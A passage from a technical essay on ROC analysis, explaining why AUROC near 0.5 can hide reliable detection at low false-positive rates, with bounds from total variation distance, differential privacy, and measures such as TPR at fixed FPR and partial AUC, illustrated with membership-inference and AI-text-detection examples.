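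If many items have a ratio of exactly *k*, the user may need to flag a random fraction of them to reach the desired FPR. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2022) includes this randomisation in its definition of the optimal ROC curve. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, randomisation is unnecessary if the likelihood functions are continuous.

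The lemma holds at every FPR, so the optimal curve lies on or above every other rule's curve, as *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) points out. The optimal curve is also concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. When the threshold drops slightly, the newly flagged items extend the curve right by their share of the negatives and up by their share of the positives, so the slope there is their likelihood ratio. The slope cannot increase because the optimal rule flags the items with the highest ratios first.

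Gneiting and Vogel prove that a score has a concave ROC curve if and only if the likelihood ratio never decreases as the score rises, or equivalently, a higher score never means a lower probability of being positive. They also warn that machine-learning papers often call these curves convex and medical papers call them proper.

### The ceiling for a concave curve

A concave curve lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points. If it passes through (0, 0), (α, *T*) and (1, 1), it lies on or above the two line segments that join these points. The area under the segments is a triangle plus a trapezium:

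α*T*/2 + (1 − α)(1 + *T*)/2 = (1 + *T* − α)/2

*A* must be at least this large, so

*T* ≤ 2*A* − 1 + α.

The area (1 + *T* − α)/2 is also the balanced accuracy at that threshold, so balanced accuracy never exceeds AUROC on a concave curve. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* uses the same two segments to approximate the AUROC of a classifier with only one known point. This approximation is a lower bound if the curve is concave. Van den Hout (2003), in *The Area under an ROC Curve with Limited Information*, derived limits on the area from a single point with and without assuming concavity, and found that the assumption tightens them.

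The table compares the two ceilings at an FPR of 0.1%.

| AUROC | Highest TPR, concave curve | Highest lift, concave curve | Highest TPR, any score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1 | 50.1% |
| 0.505 | 1.1% | 11 | 50.6% |
| 0.51 | 2.1% | 21 | 51.1% |
| 0.52 | 4.1% | 41 | 52.1% |
| 0.55 | 10.1% | 101 | 55.1% |

A concave ROC curve never goes below the diagonal, so it can have *A* = 0.5 only if it is the diagonal, where TPR equals FPR at every threshold. Khajavi and Kuh (2016), in *The Quality of the Covariance Selection Through Detection Problem and AUC Bounds*, accordingly give the AUROC of a likelihood-ratio test a range from 0.5 to 1. For a score with a concave curve, a true AUROC of 0.5 proves that the score is useless at every threshold. If the score is the likelihood ratio of everything a classifier could observe, an AUROC of 0.5 also proves that no classifier could separate the classes.

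The concave ceiling allows useful detection even when AUROC is only slightly above 0.5. At *A* = 0.505 and an FPR of 0.1%, pure dilution reaches a TPR of 1.099% against a ceiling of 1.1%, so it is nearly the best case for a correctly ordered score. Other scores may fall far short of the ceiling. For example, the two normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and 2 have an AUROC of about 0.70 after rescoring by distance from zero. At the same FPR, their ceiling is 41%, but the actual TPR is 10%.

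Both ceilings refer to the true AUROC, which a researcher can only estimate. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the standard error was about 0.013, so a measured value of 0.50 would be compatible with a true value of about 0.525. Even if the ROC curve is concave, that true value would allow a TPR of up to 5.1% at an FPR of 0.1%, a lift of 51. A chance-level estimate from an evaluation of that size therefore does not rule out useful detection at low FPRs.

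### What a dip below the diagonal means

A curve that goes below the diagonal cannot be concave, so the score must rank some items in the wrong order. If TPR is lower than FPR at some threshold, positives make up a smaller share of the items above that threshold than of the items below it. In the same normal example before rescoring, a threshold with an FPR of 90% has a TPR of only 73.9%. This leaves 10% of the negatives and 26.1% of the positives unflagged, so an unflagged item is more likely to be positive than a flagged one.

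Ghosal and Chen (2024), in *A placement-value based approach to concave ROC analysis*, describe curves that cross the diagonal either in an S-shape or with a small hook at one end. They call these curves suboptimal because better points exist with the same TPR or the same FPR. Where the curve is below the diagonal, flagging items at random reaches such a point on the diagonal. Stein, in *General bounds on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, separates "well-behaved" from "pathological" curves and shows that transforming the predictions can sometimes turn a pathological curve into a well-behaved one with a higher AUROC.

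If *A* is exactly 0.5 and the curve rises above the diagonal anywhere, it must also fall below it somewhere, because the areas above and below the diagonal must be equal. But the dip may be far too small to see. Suppose the highest-scoring 1.1% of positives are mixed with the top 0.1% of negatives, the next 1% of negatives rank above all the other positives, and the remaining scores have the same distribution in both classes. TPR is then 1.1% at an FPR of 0.1%, but the curve returns to the diagonal at an FPR of 1.1%, and AUROC is only about 0.50005. An equally small deviation below the diagonal, anywhere else in the ranking, would bring AUROC back to 0.5. A concave curve would need an AUROC of at least 0.505 to reach the same TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

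The concave ceiling also provides a check on published results. The MoPe attack of Wang and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.487 on the smallest model and a TPR of 2.5% at an FPR of 1%. A concave curve with that TPR must have an AUROC of at least 0.5075, so either the attack ranks some texts in the wrong order or the measurements are off. The gap between the two AUROCs is only about 1.6 standard errors, so sampling error is a plausible explanation.

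### Repairing the curve

A user can improve on a non-concave ROC curve, without knowing why it has that shape, by choosing at random between two thresholds for each item. If one threshold gives an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 30%, and the other flags everything, then using the second for one item in nine gives an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 37.8%. Changing how often each threshold is used moves the result along the straight line between their two points. With suitable pairs of thresholds, the user can reach every point on the concave hull, which is the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the original. *Decomposing and Tracing Mutual Information by Quantifying Reachable Decision Regions* therefore distinguishes a classifier's ROC curve from the larger set of results a user can achieve with it.

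Gneiting and Vogel describe how the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm produces the hull without choosing between thresholds. The algorithm merges neighbouring scores into a single score when the higher score has the lower share of positives. It repeats this until the share of positives never falls as the score rises.

Randomising and merging both keep the basic order of the scores, but reordering the scores can do better. *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* (Medlock and Oppenheim, 2020) shows how to construct the optimal curve for a score from its ordinary ROC curve. The method cuts the curve into segments, arranges them from steepest to flattest, and joins them end to end. The slope of each segment is its likelihood ratio, so this amounts to flagging items from the highest likelihood ratio to the lowest. For the score with three values, the methods compare as follows.

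| Method | TPR at 20% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original order (high, middle, low) | 35% | 0.5 |
| Randomising between thresholds | 37.8% | 0.6 |
| Order of likelihood ratio (high and low together, then middle) | 60% | 0.7 |

The hull may not improve TPR at low FPRs. In the normal example, the upper tail of the original curve is already concave and lies on the hull, so randomising leaves TPR at an FPR of 0.1% unchanged at 6.1%. Rescoring by distance from zero raises it to 10.0%.

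The hull of a measured curve also tends to be too high. It never goes below the diagonal, so its area is at least 0.5 even if the scores are random. The eight-item example near the start has an AUROC of 0.5, but its hull has an area of 0.72. Merging scores therefore requires data separate from the final evaluation data, as rescoring does.

### When a trained classifier's curve is likely to be concave

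The best reason to expect a concave curve is that the score accurately estimates the probability that an item is positive. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* notes that this probability always rises with the likelihood ratio, so ranking items by either gives the same order. The estimates can be too high or too low as long as their order is right. Many classifiers train on labelled examples with a penalty that is smallest, on average, when the output equals the true probability, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, they should rank items in nearly the right order.

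Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, train a classifier to tell two samples apart and convert its output into an estimated likelihood ratio. They correctly note that if the true likelihood ratio has an AUROC of 0.5, no classifier can distinguish the two distributions. They also write that an estimated ratio with an AUROC of 0.5 "cannot distinguish" them, but this does not follow, because training does not guarantee an accurate estimate. An estimate that ranked the three-valued score as high, middle, low would have an AUROC of 0.5 and still catch 30% of positives at an FPR of 10%.

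Medlock and Oppenheim explain why the likelihood ratio is hard to estimate well. Its denominator is the density of negatives, which is tiny among the items that matter most at low FPRs, so a small error there can cause a large error in the ratio. A classifier may therefore rank items well overall but badly at the very top, where a little misordering hardly affects AUROC.

Many scores do not estimate a probability. Membership-inference attacks often use a model's error on a text, and a monitor might use the similarity between an output and known examples of harm. Such a score may be useful, but a higher value is not guaranteed to mean a more suspicious item. In the pooled example of poems and contracts, every item that scores 4 or 2 is positive and every item that scores 3 or 1 is negative, so the likelihood ratio alternates between infinity and zero.

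Normally distributed scores do not guarantee concavity either. Gneiting and Vogel note that the curve is concave only if the two distributions have equal spreads. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating radiologists' ratings, measures the departure from concavity by the difference in means divided by the difference in standard deviations. It treats the departure as noticeable if this ratio is between −2 and 2, and cites a value of about 4 as typical of many studies, which puts the crossing too close to the corner to see. Near chance level, however, the difference in means is small, so a slight difference in spread is enough to make the departure noticeable. At an AUROC of 0.52, the ratio falls below 2 if the standard deviation of positives is about 4% larger than that of negatives.

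Some researchers assume ROC curves are concave because a sensible judge should produce a concave curve. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) cites an argument that radiologists' curves should have this shape if they perform at least as well as guessing. A classifier with a chance-level AUROC may not meet that condition. Gneiting and Vogel quote medical researchers who call it "irrational" to base decisions directly on a score with a non-concave curve. This objection is a good reason to repair such a score, but not evidence that existing scores have concave curves. Gneiting and Vogel observe that ROC curves from real data are typically not concave, although sampling noise alone would make most of them irregular.

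A published ROC curve may also be smooth and concave because of the method used to fit it. Ghosal and Chen's method and the one in *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* both force the fitted curve to be concave. This constraint can improve the estimate if the true curve is concave, but it would hide a real dip.

A direct way to check whether the ROC curve is concave is to divide the highest-scoring items into narrow slices and count the positives and negatives in each. If the curve is concave, the ratio of positives to negatives should not rise as scores fall, apart from sampling noise. In the example with an AUROC of 0.50005, an evaluation with 10,000 items per class would have 110 positives and 10 negatives at the top, followed by 100 negatives. Narrow slices would show that gap clearly, but a slice covering the top 10% of each class would contain 1,000 of each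 and look like chance.

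## Bounds from the distance between the two classes

The ceilings above are based on the AUROC of one score, and another score might do better on the same items. To show that no classifier could find a reliable subset, a researcher needs a limit on how much the two classes differ. A common measure is the total variation distance (TV), which runs from 0 for identical classes to 1 for classes that don't overlap. A small TV keeps every AUROC close to 0.5, but it still allows a reliable subset about as large as the TV. A limit on the ratio of TPR to FPR restricts the TPR much more tightly at low FPRs.

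### The largest possible gap between TPR and FPR

Any rule for flagging items amounts to a set *S* of observations that trigger a flag. If *P*(*S*) is the share of positives in that set and *Q*(*S*) is the share of negatives, then TPR = *P*(*S*) and FPR = *Q*(*S*). TV is the largest value of *P*(*S*) − *Q*(*S*) over all possible sets, so every rule satisfies

TPR ≤ FPR + TV.

Rules that flag some items at random obey the same limit, because their TPR and FPR are averages over deterministic rules. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, bases an entire analysis of essay detection on this inequality.

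The rule that reaches the limit flags every observation that is more common among positives than among negatives. For the three-valued score from the previous section, it flags the high and low scores, with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 20%, so TV is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' shares at each value gives the same answer, (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4.

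On an ROC plot, the limit is a line parallel to the diagonal and TV above it. Reversing a ranking turns a point below the diagonal into one above it, so no ROC curve for the two classes can fall more than TV below the diagonal either. The best possible curve touches the upper limit where the curve's slope is 1, which is where the likelihood ratio passes 1. Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022) point out in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* that TV can be read off the plot as the height where this tangent line meets the vertical axis. The best possible balanced accuracy is (1 + TV)/2.

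### From TV to the best possible AUROC

Let *A*\* be the AUROC of the likelihood ratio of everything a classifier could observe. No score can have a higher AUROC on the same two classes. TV limits *A*\* on both sides:

TV/2 ≤ *A*\* − 0.5 ≤ TV − TV²/2.

The lower limit follows from the earlier ceiling for a concave curve, *T* ≤ 2*A* − 1 + α. The best curve is concave and reaches a TPR of α + TV at some FPR α, so 2*A* − 1 ≥ TV.

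The curve cannot rise above the upper edge of the band or the top of the plot, so the area under it excludes a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − TV. The triangle's area is (1 − TV)²/2, so the AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 0.5 + TV − TV²/2.

Both limits are attainable. Dilution with *s* = TV reaches the lower one, as does any pair of classes whose likelihood ratio takes only two values. The three-valued score, for example, has ratios of 3 and 0.5, and its *A*\* was 0.7, or 0.5 + 0.4/2. Two classes with a TV of 0.05 reach the upper limit if negatives are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and positives evenly from 0.05 to 1.05. Then 5% of positives lie above every negative, 5% of negatives lie below every positive, and the two distributions coincide everywhere else. *A*\* is 0.549, compared with 0.525 for dilution.

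The upper limit is best known from *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), in which Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues prove it for any detector of machine-written text. They also show that, for any distribution of human text, some distribution of machine text and some detector reach the limit exactly. Lin and colleagues derive the same formula for membership inference against generative models. Their formula for the limiting curve contains a misprint. The flat part should start at an FPR of 1 − TV, not at TV.

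#### Constants for a different scale

Chen and Lei give a different relation, in which *A*\* − 0.5 lies between a quarter and a half of the total variation distance (TV). It comes from *Asymptotic Distribution-Free Independence Test for High Dimension Data* (Cai, Lei and Roeder, 2021). Neither paper states the scale of TV next to the result, but the constants cannot be right if TV runs from 0 to 1. In the example of evenly spread classes, TV is 0.05 and *A*\* − 0.5 is 0.049, almost twice the maximum of 0.025 that the relation allows.

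Some definitions of TV omit the factor of one half, so that it runs from 0 to 2. On that scale the example has a distance of 0.1, and the printed limits become 0.025 and 0.05, which are correct. They match the limits above except that the upper one lacks the small term TV²/2. The mistake matters when converting an AUROC into a distance. An *A*\* of 0.525 implies a TV between 0.025 and 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, but the printed constants give a range of 0.05 to 0.1.

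### Why a small TV does not protect the tail

The value of a flag depends on its lift, the ratio of TPR to FPR. Because TPR − FPR is at most TV, lift is at most 1 + TV/FPR, and this limit grows as FPR shrinks. If TV is 0.05, lift can be at most 1.1 at an FPR of 50%, 6 at 1%, and 51 at 0.1%.

Garland considers a university that requires an FPR below 1% for every student. If the TV between machine text and the most similar student's writing is 0.05, no detector can meet that requirement and catch more than 6% of machine-written essays. This limit is severe for a university that hopes to catch most of them, but it still allows a detector to flag machine-written essays six times as often as that student's own. At a TV of 0.2, the theorem of Sadasivan and colleagues limits AUROC to 0.68, but under dilution a detector could still catch 20% of machine-written texts with no false positives.

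Lin and colleagues mention a privacy example in which a company holds 1,000 customer records and publishes 50 of them, chosen at random and unaltered. An attacker who looks for a particular customer in the release will find them 5% of the time if they were among the 1,000, and never if they were not. TV between these two cases is only 0.05, even though the release completely exposes 50 people.

The same paper proves that generative adversarial networks (GANs), which generate images and other data, become harder to attack as their training sets grow. For *m* training records, the limit on TPR − FPR shrinks in proportion to *m*^(−1/4), even for an attacker who knows the exact distribution of the generated data, so halving the limit takes sixteen times as many records. Lin and colleagues describe GANs as inherently robust to membership inference on this basis, but a small group of records could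 still be exposed without TPR − FPR exceeding the limit. They acknowledge that one of their assumptions is unlikely to hold strictly in practice and that the limit depends on unknown constants.

A limit on TV protects the tail if TV is far smaller than the FPR of interest. To keep lift below 1.1 at an FPR of 0.1%, TV would have to be at most 0.0001. *A*\* would then be at most 0.5001, which is too close to 0.5 for an ordinary evaluation to confirm.

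### Bounds on the ratio

Suppose that no observation is more than *e*^ε times as likely for a positive as for a negative, where ε is a small positive number. Adding up the probabilities of all flagged observations then gives

TPR ≤ *e*^ε · FPR.

Lift is therefore at most *e*^ε at every threshold, however low the FPR. For ε = 0.1, this limit is about 1.105. If the likelihood ratio also never falls below *e*^(−ε), the same argument applies to the unflagged items and limits the right-hand part of the curve. Together, the two limits on the ratio imply that TV is at most (*e*^ε − 1)/(*e*^ε + 1), or about 0.05 for ε = 0.1, but a limit on TV does not imply a limit on the ratio.

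A strict ratio bound fails if even one possible observation violates it. Differential privacy, a formal standard for procedures that release information about a database, therefore often allows a small exception, δ. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give the usual definition. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record and any set *S* of outputs,

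Pr(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε · Pr(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ.

If *D* contains a certain record and *D*′ does not, an attacker can flag the record as present whenever the output falls in *S*. The left side is then the attacker's TPR, and the probability on the right is the FPR, so

TPR ≤ *e*^ε · FPR + δ.

Kairouz and colleagues prove that a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when every possible attack satisfies two conditions on false alarms and missed detections. One is this inequality. The other swaps the roles of the two databases, which gives TPR ≤ 1 − *e*^(−ε)(1 − δ − FPR).

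On an ROC plot, the first limit meets the vertical axis at height δ, so δ corresponds to the separable share *s* in dilution. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) constructs a procedure whose output reveals with probability δ which database it came from, and otherwise obeys a ratio bound. Setting ε to 0 leaves TPR ≤ FPR + δ, which is a limit on TV. *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) plots this special case next to the pure ratio bound, where δ is 0.

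The guarantee is therefore informative only at FPRs well above δ. Kairouz and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001 in one illustration. These values limit lift to 2.1 at an FPR of 0.1% but allow a lift of up to 11 at 0.01%. The company that publishes 50 of its 1,000 records satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.05. This is why Lin and colleagues consider δ meaningful only if it is much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

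### Trade-off functions

A single pair of ε and δ describes the best ROC curve only roughly. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, replace it with a limit on the whole curve. Their trade-off function gives, for each FPR α, the smallest share of positives that any rule must miss:

*f*(α) = 1 − (highest TPR at an FPR of at most α).

The trade-off function is 1 minus the best possible ROC curve. It equals 1 − α at FPR α if the two classes are identical, and lower values mean that the classes are easier to separate. A procedure is *f*-differentially private if, for every pair of databases that differ in one record, the trade-off function is never below a chosen function *f*. No attack can then have a TPR above 1 − *f*(α) at any FPR α.

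*Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) states that *f* must be convex, continuous and non-increasing, and must never exceed 1 − α. The best ROC curve is 1 − *f*, so it is concave, never falls and never goes below the diagonal. According to *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024), any definition of differential privacy corresponds to some family of trade-off functions, so the framework can express everything the older definitions could.

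Each pair (ε, δ) corresponds to a straight line that touches the curve, as *Sharp Composition Bounds for Gaussian Differential Privacy via Edgeworth Expansion* (2020) illustrates. A line that fits well in one place may be far too generous elsewhere. Normally distributed scores with equal spread show by how much. If the means are μ standard deviations apart, *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives the trade-off function as

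*f*(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, as before. With μ = 0.125, TV is about 0.05, and the formula gives a TPR of 0.15% at an FPR of 0.1%. The same two distributions satisfy the (ε, δ) condition for many pairs of values, which lead to very different ceilings at that FPR:

| ε | δ | Highest TPR that the pair allows at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 5.1% |
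| 0.1 | 0.016 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.165% |

All three statements are true, but a reader who saw only the first would greatly overestimate the risk in the tail. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) therefore recommends that researchers stop reporting ε at a fixed δ and instead analyse the full curve and report a value of μ whose normal curve safely bounds it.

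### Two pairs of classes with the same TV

Two pairs of classes can have the same TV and the same *A*\* but differ enormously at low FPRs.

In the first pair, each item gives only a "yes" or a "no". Positives give a "yes" 52.5% of the time and negatives 47.5%. This is randomised response, which protects people who answer sensitive survey questions by making their answers unreliable. Each answer is 52.5/47.5 = 1.105 times as likely from one class as from the other, so all likelihood ratios lie between *e*^(−0.1) and *e*^0.1. TV is 0.05 and *A*\* is 0.525.

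The second pair is dilution with *s* = 5%, where one positive in twenty is unmistakable and the others look exactly like negatives. TV is again 0.05 and *A*\* is 0.525. The table shows the highest TPR any classifier could reach on each pair. It also includes the two normal distributions above, which have the same TV but a higher *A*\* of 0.535.

| FPR | Randomised response | Two normal distributions | Dilution |
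|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.011% | 0.016% | 5.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.15% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 12.4% | 14.5% |
| 47.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 50.1% |
| 90% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 90.5% |

With 10,000 items per class, a threshold that flags 10 negatives would flag about 11 positives under randomised response and about 510 under dilution. Under randomised response, every "yes" looks the same, so the user would have to flag about one in 475 of them at random to get this FPR.

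The two curves have equal areas because randomised response does much worse in the narrow tail but slightly better over a wide range of moderate FPRs. The best possible balanced accuracy is also 0.525 in both cases. AUROC, TV and balanced accuracy therefore cannot distinguish the two kinds of difference, even if a researcher knows their exact values for the best possible classifier.

The normal distributions are much closer to randomised response than to dilution. Their likelihood ratio has no upper limit, so no pure ratio bound holds, but it rises so slowly that lift is only about 1.6 at an FPR of 0.01%. A pair of classes can therefore be safe in the tail for practical purposes without satisfying a pure ratio bound.

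### Where a guarantee can come from

The most dependable ratio bounds come from randomness added deliberately. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a disease. It adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of *e*^ε for every unit of distance from its centre. Adding or removing one patient moves the centre of the published number's distribution by at most one unit, so the probability of any published number changes by a factor of at most *e*^ε. The hospital can prove this from the formula for the noise, without data on attacks. For ε = 0.1, the published number differs from the true count by 10 on average.

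*Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) notes that exact trade-off functions are available for many standard procedures, and plots those for Laplace noise, Gaussian noise and random sampling of records. Model developers can get a similar guarantee by adding noise during training, but according to Lin and colleagues, the noise sometimes makes the data completely useless.

Such a guarantee covers every score later computed from the output. Kairouz and colleagues prove that processing the output without going back to the database cannot make the two cases easier to distinguish. The guarantee also holds when results are averaged over people, provided that each person's presence in the database is independent of everyone else's. Because the bound applies to each person separately, it limits the exposure of even a small group that an average would obscure.

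In cryptography, two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if TPR and FPR differ by a negligible amount for every test that runs in a feasible amount of time. Like TV, this limits the difference between TPR and FPR, but the limit is small enough to constrain lift even at low FPRs. If the difference is at most one in a trillion, lift at an FPR of 0.1% can exceed 1 by at most one in a billion. The guarantee does not cover an attacker with unlimited time, who could try every key and might separate the classes almost perfectly. It also usually rests on the unproven assumption that some mathematical problem is hard to solve.

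Chen and Lei describe outcome indistinguishability, a related idea from research on algorithmic fairness. A model that predicts outcomes meets this standard if no test in a chosen class flags its simulated outcomes and real ones at rates that differ by more than a tolerance ε. Despite the notation, ε limits the difference between the rates, not their ratio. A tolerance of 0.05 would permit the same kind of reliable subset as a TV of 0.05.

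#### Why samples are not enough

Most comparisons in this field have neither kind of guarantee. Nobody designed the distribution of human essays or of honest answers, so researchers have to rely on samples to compare them with machine-written essays or dishonest answers.

Samples can show that two classes differ by at least a certain amount. If a classifier correctly labels a fraction *a* of new items, with equal numbers in each class, TV is at least 2*a* − 1, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 52.5% therefore means that TV is at least 0.05. Chen and Lei's test similarly turns a classifier's AUROC on new items into a lower confidence limit for *A*\* − 0.5. A better classifier might raise either bound. Garland therefore warns that a classifier's failure to beat 50% accuracy is not evidence of a small TV unless there is reason to think the classifier is close to the best possible.

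Calculating TV directly from the samples does not give a useful estimate either. If a researcher collects 1,000 human essays and 1,000 machine-written ones, no essay will appear in both collections. Treating the collections as the full distributions therefore gives a TV of 1, because a rule that lists the machine-written essays separates them perfectly. The lower bound from a classifier might be close to 0 on the same data. Narrowing this gap requires assumptions about how likely each source is to produce essays that were not collected, and Sadasivan and colleagues call estimating the true TV between distributions of text extremely challenging.

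Ratio bounds are even harder to establish because they depend on the rarest events. Suppose one positive in a million contains a phrase that no negative contains. The likelihood ratio of that phrase is infinite, so no pure ratio bound holds, although the phrase adds at most 0.000001 to TV. A sample of 10,000 positives would miss it 99% of the time. A δ of at least one in a million would cover this phrase, but the researcher would still have to show that all such phrases together, including those absent from the sample, appear in no more than a fraction δ of the positives.

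## Measures that look only at the low false-positive range

Few comparisons have a guarantee about the tail, so researchers usually must look for a reliable subset in measured scores. They can report the TPR at one low FPR, plot the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, or calculate the area under the left-hand end of the curve. A single TPR or a logarithmic plot shows a small subset clearly if the evaluation has enough negatives. The area can still hide the subset, depending on how the researcher rescales it.

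### TPR at a fixed FPR

The TPR at an FPR of α is the share of positives that score above a threshold set so that a share α of the negatives scores above it. With 10,000 negatives and α = 0.1%, the threshold is the eleventh-highest negative score, which gives ten false positives.

Carlini and colleagues recommend this measure for membership inference, with α set to 0.1% or 0.001%, for example. They prefer it to precision, the share of flagged items that are positive, because precision depends on the proportion of records that are members, which is often unknown. Other papers use a less strict limit. *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) reports TPR at an FPR of 1% next to AUROCs for attacks on image classifiers. It describes some of those AUROCs, from 0.53 to 0.62, as near chance.

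When scores are tied, no threshold may give exactly the chosen FPR. Suppose the target is 0.1%, and of 10,000 negatives, eight score above 0.97 and seven score exactly 0.97. Flagging only scores above 0.97 gives an FPR of 0.08%, and including those at 0.97 raises it to 0.15%. If 60 of 10,000 positives score above 0.97 and 30 score exactly 0.97, the TPR is 0.6% at the stricter threshold and 0.9% at the looser one. A cautious researcher would report 0.6%. Linear interpolation gives 0.69%, which a user could achieve on average by flagging a random two sevenths of the items at 0.97. Reporting 0.9% would be wrong, because the looser threshold produces fifteen false positives and the target allows only ten.

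The number of negatives limits how low α can go, because with *n* negatives the smallest nonzero FPR is 1/*n*. In the main example of Carlini and colleagues, 25,000 images serve as non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% means 25 false positives, but 0.001% would mean a quarter of one. At that level, a researcher with a single model could report only the TPR at zero false positives, and would need results from several models to measure an FPR of 0.001%.

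The measure covers only one point on the curve, so a badly chosen α can miss the subset. In the dilution example with *s* = 1%, TPR is 10.9% at an FPR of 10%, close to the 10% expected by chance. An α that is too low can also miss a subset if a few negatives score as high as its best members. Because the measure uses only the highest scores, it doesn't show whether a classifier can reliably identify some negatives by their low scores. A user who cares about those items needs to swap the classes and measure again.

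### Logarithmic axes

A full ROC curve shows every α at once, but on linear axes the tail is too narrow to read. If the plot is 10 cm wide, FPRs from 0 to 1% take up the first millimetre. On a logarithmic axis from 0.01% to 100%, each factor of ten gets the same width, so FPRs up to 1% take up half of the plot.

If both axes are logarithmic and have the same range, chance is still the diagonal, because TPR equals FPR along it. A curve's height above the diagonal now shows its lift, so a lift of 10 is always one factor of ten above the diagonal. If only the FPR axis is logarithmic, chance is a curve that stays close to the bottom and rises steeply near the right edge. A subset of 1% is then almost as hard to see as on ordinary axes, because its height on the plot is still only 1%.

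On logarithmic axes, dilution gives the curve a distinctive shape. For *s* = 1%, the curve is nearly flat at a TPR of about 1% on the left, then bends upwards to join the diagonal as FPR rises past 1%. Its lift is 11 at an FPR of 0.1% and 101 at 0.01%. On linear axes, the same curve is never more than 1% of the plot's height above the diagonal.

Carlini and colleagues plot the ROC curve of a simple attack on both linear and logarithmic axes. The attack treats a record as a member if the model's error on it is small. Its balanced accuracy is 60%, but the logarithmic plot shows that it catches no members at an FPR of 0.1%. This is the reverse of the problem with dilution, because the summary measure hides a failure at low FPRs rather than a success. Carlini and colleagues recommend always publishing the full curve on logarithmic axes, with the TPR at one fixed FPR as an optional summary.

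Logarithmic axes make the right-hand end of the curve harder to read. In the normal example with unequal spreads, TPR is 73.9% at an FPR of 90%. The curve is 1.6 cm below the diagonal at that point on an ordinary plot 10 cm high, but only about 2 mm below it on a logarithmic plot of the same size that starts at 0.01%. Researchers therefore need both plots to detect cancellation. The left-hand end of the logarithmic plot also depends on very few items. With 10,000 negatives, the ten highest-scoring ones determine the leftmost quarter of the curve.

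### Partial AUC

The partial AUC averages over a range of low FPRs instead of relying on one point. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, proposed calculating the area under part of the curve for comparisons in which only some FPRs matter. For FPRs from 0 to α, the raw area is

area(α) = ∫₀^α TPR(*t*) d*t*.

A perfect classifier has a TPR of 1 throughout, so its area is α. A random one has TPR = FPR, so the region under its curve is a triangle with area α²/2.

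*Partial AUC Estimation and Regression* (Dodd and Pepe, 2003) shows that the raw area is the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative and that this negative is among the highest-scoring share α of negatives. Dividing the area by α gives the probability that a random positive outscores a random member of that top group, which is also the average TPR over the range. For a random score, this probability is α/2, far below 0.5, because few positives outscore the highest-scoring negatives by chance.

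In the eight-item example near the start, the negatives score 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and one of the four positives outscores the negative at 0.8. For α = 25%, the range covers only that negative, so the raw area is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, twice the chance area of 0.03125. For α = 50%, the range also covers the negative at 0.7, and the same positive is the only one that outscores it. The raw area is then 0.125, which equals the chance area.

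If α falls between the false-positive rates at two thresholds, statistics packages such as MedCalc estimate the TPR at α by linear interpolation. *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) describes software that does the same, and notes that joining the points with straight lines consistently underestimates the full AUROC of scores with only a few possible values.

Fitting a smooth curve is riskier than counting pairs directly. Dodd and Pepe simulated a test in which 30% of positives scored about five standard deviations higher than the negatives and the rest had the same distribution as the negatives. This is dilution with *s* = 30%, apart from a tiny overlap. With 200 items in each class, three methods that fit smooth curves based on normal distributions gave average AUROCs within 10% of the true value. But for FPRs up to 5%, one method's area was 81% too low, which would hide most of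 the reliable subset, and another's was 46% too high. Counting pairs directly was accurate to about 1%.

#### McClish's standardisation

Raw areas are hard to compare across studies because their maximum depends on α. McClish's standardisation puts them on the familiar scale of AUROC, where a random score has 0.5 and a perfect one has 1:

standardised value = 0.5 · (1 + (area − α²/2) / (α − α²/2)).

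The fraction is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain. Robin and colleagues used a clinical scale to predict which of 141 patients with a brain haemorrhage would do badly, and considered FPRs up to 10%. The raw area was 0.031, compared with 0.005 for chance and 0.1 for a perfect test, so the standardised value was 0.637. That value seems modest, although the raw area was more than six times the chance area.

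### The blind spot of the standardised value

The familiar scale is a disadvantage when the reliable subset is small. Under dilution, TPR(*t*) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*t*, so the raw area is

area(α) = *s*α + (1 − *s*)α²/2.

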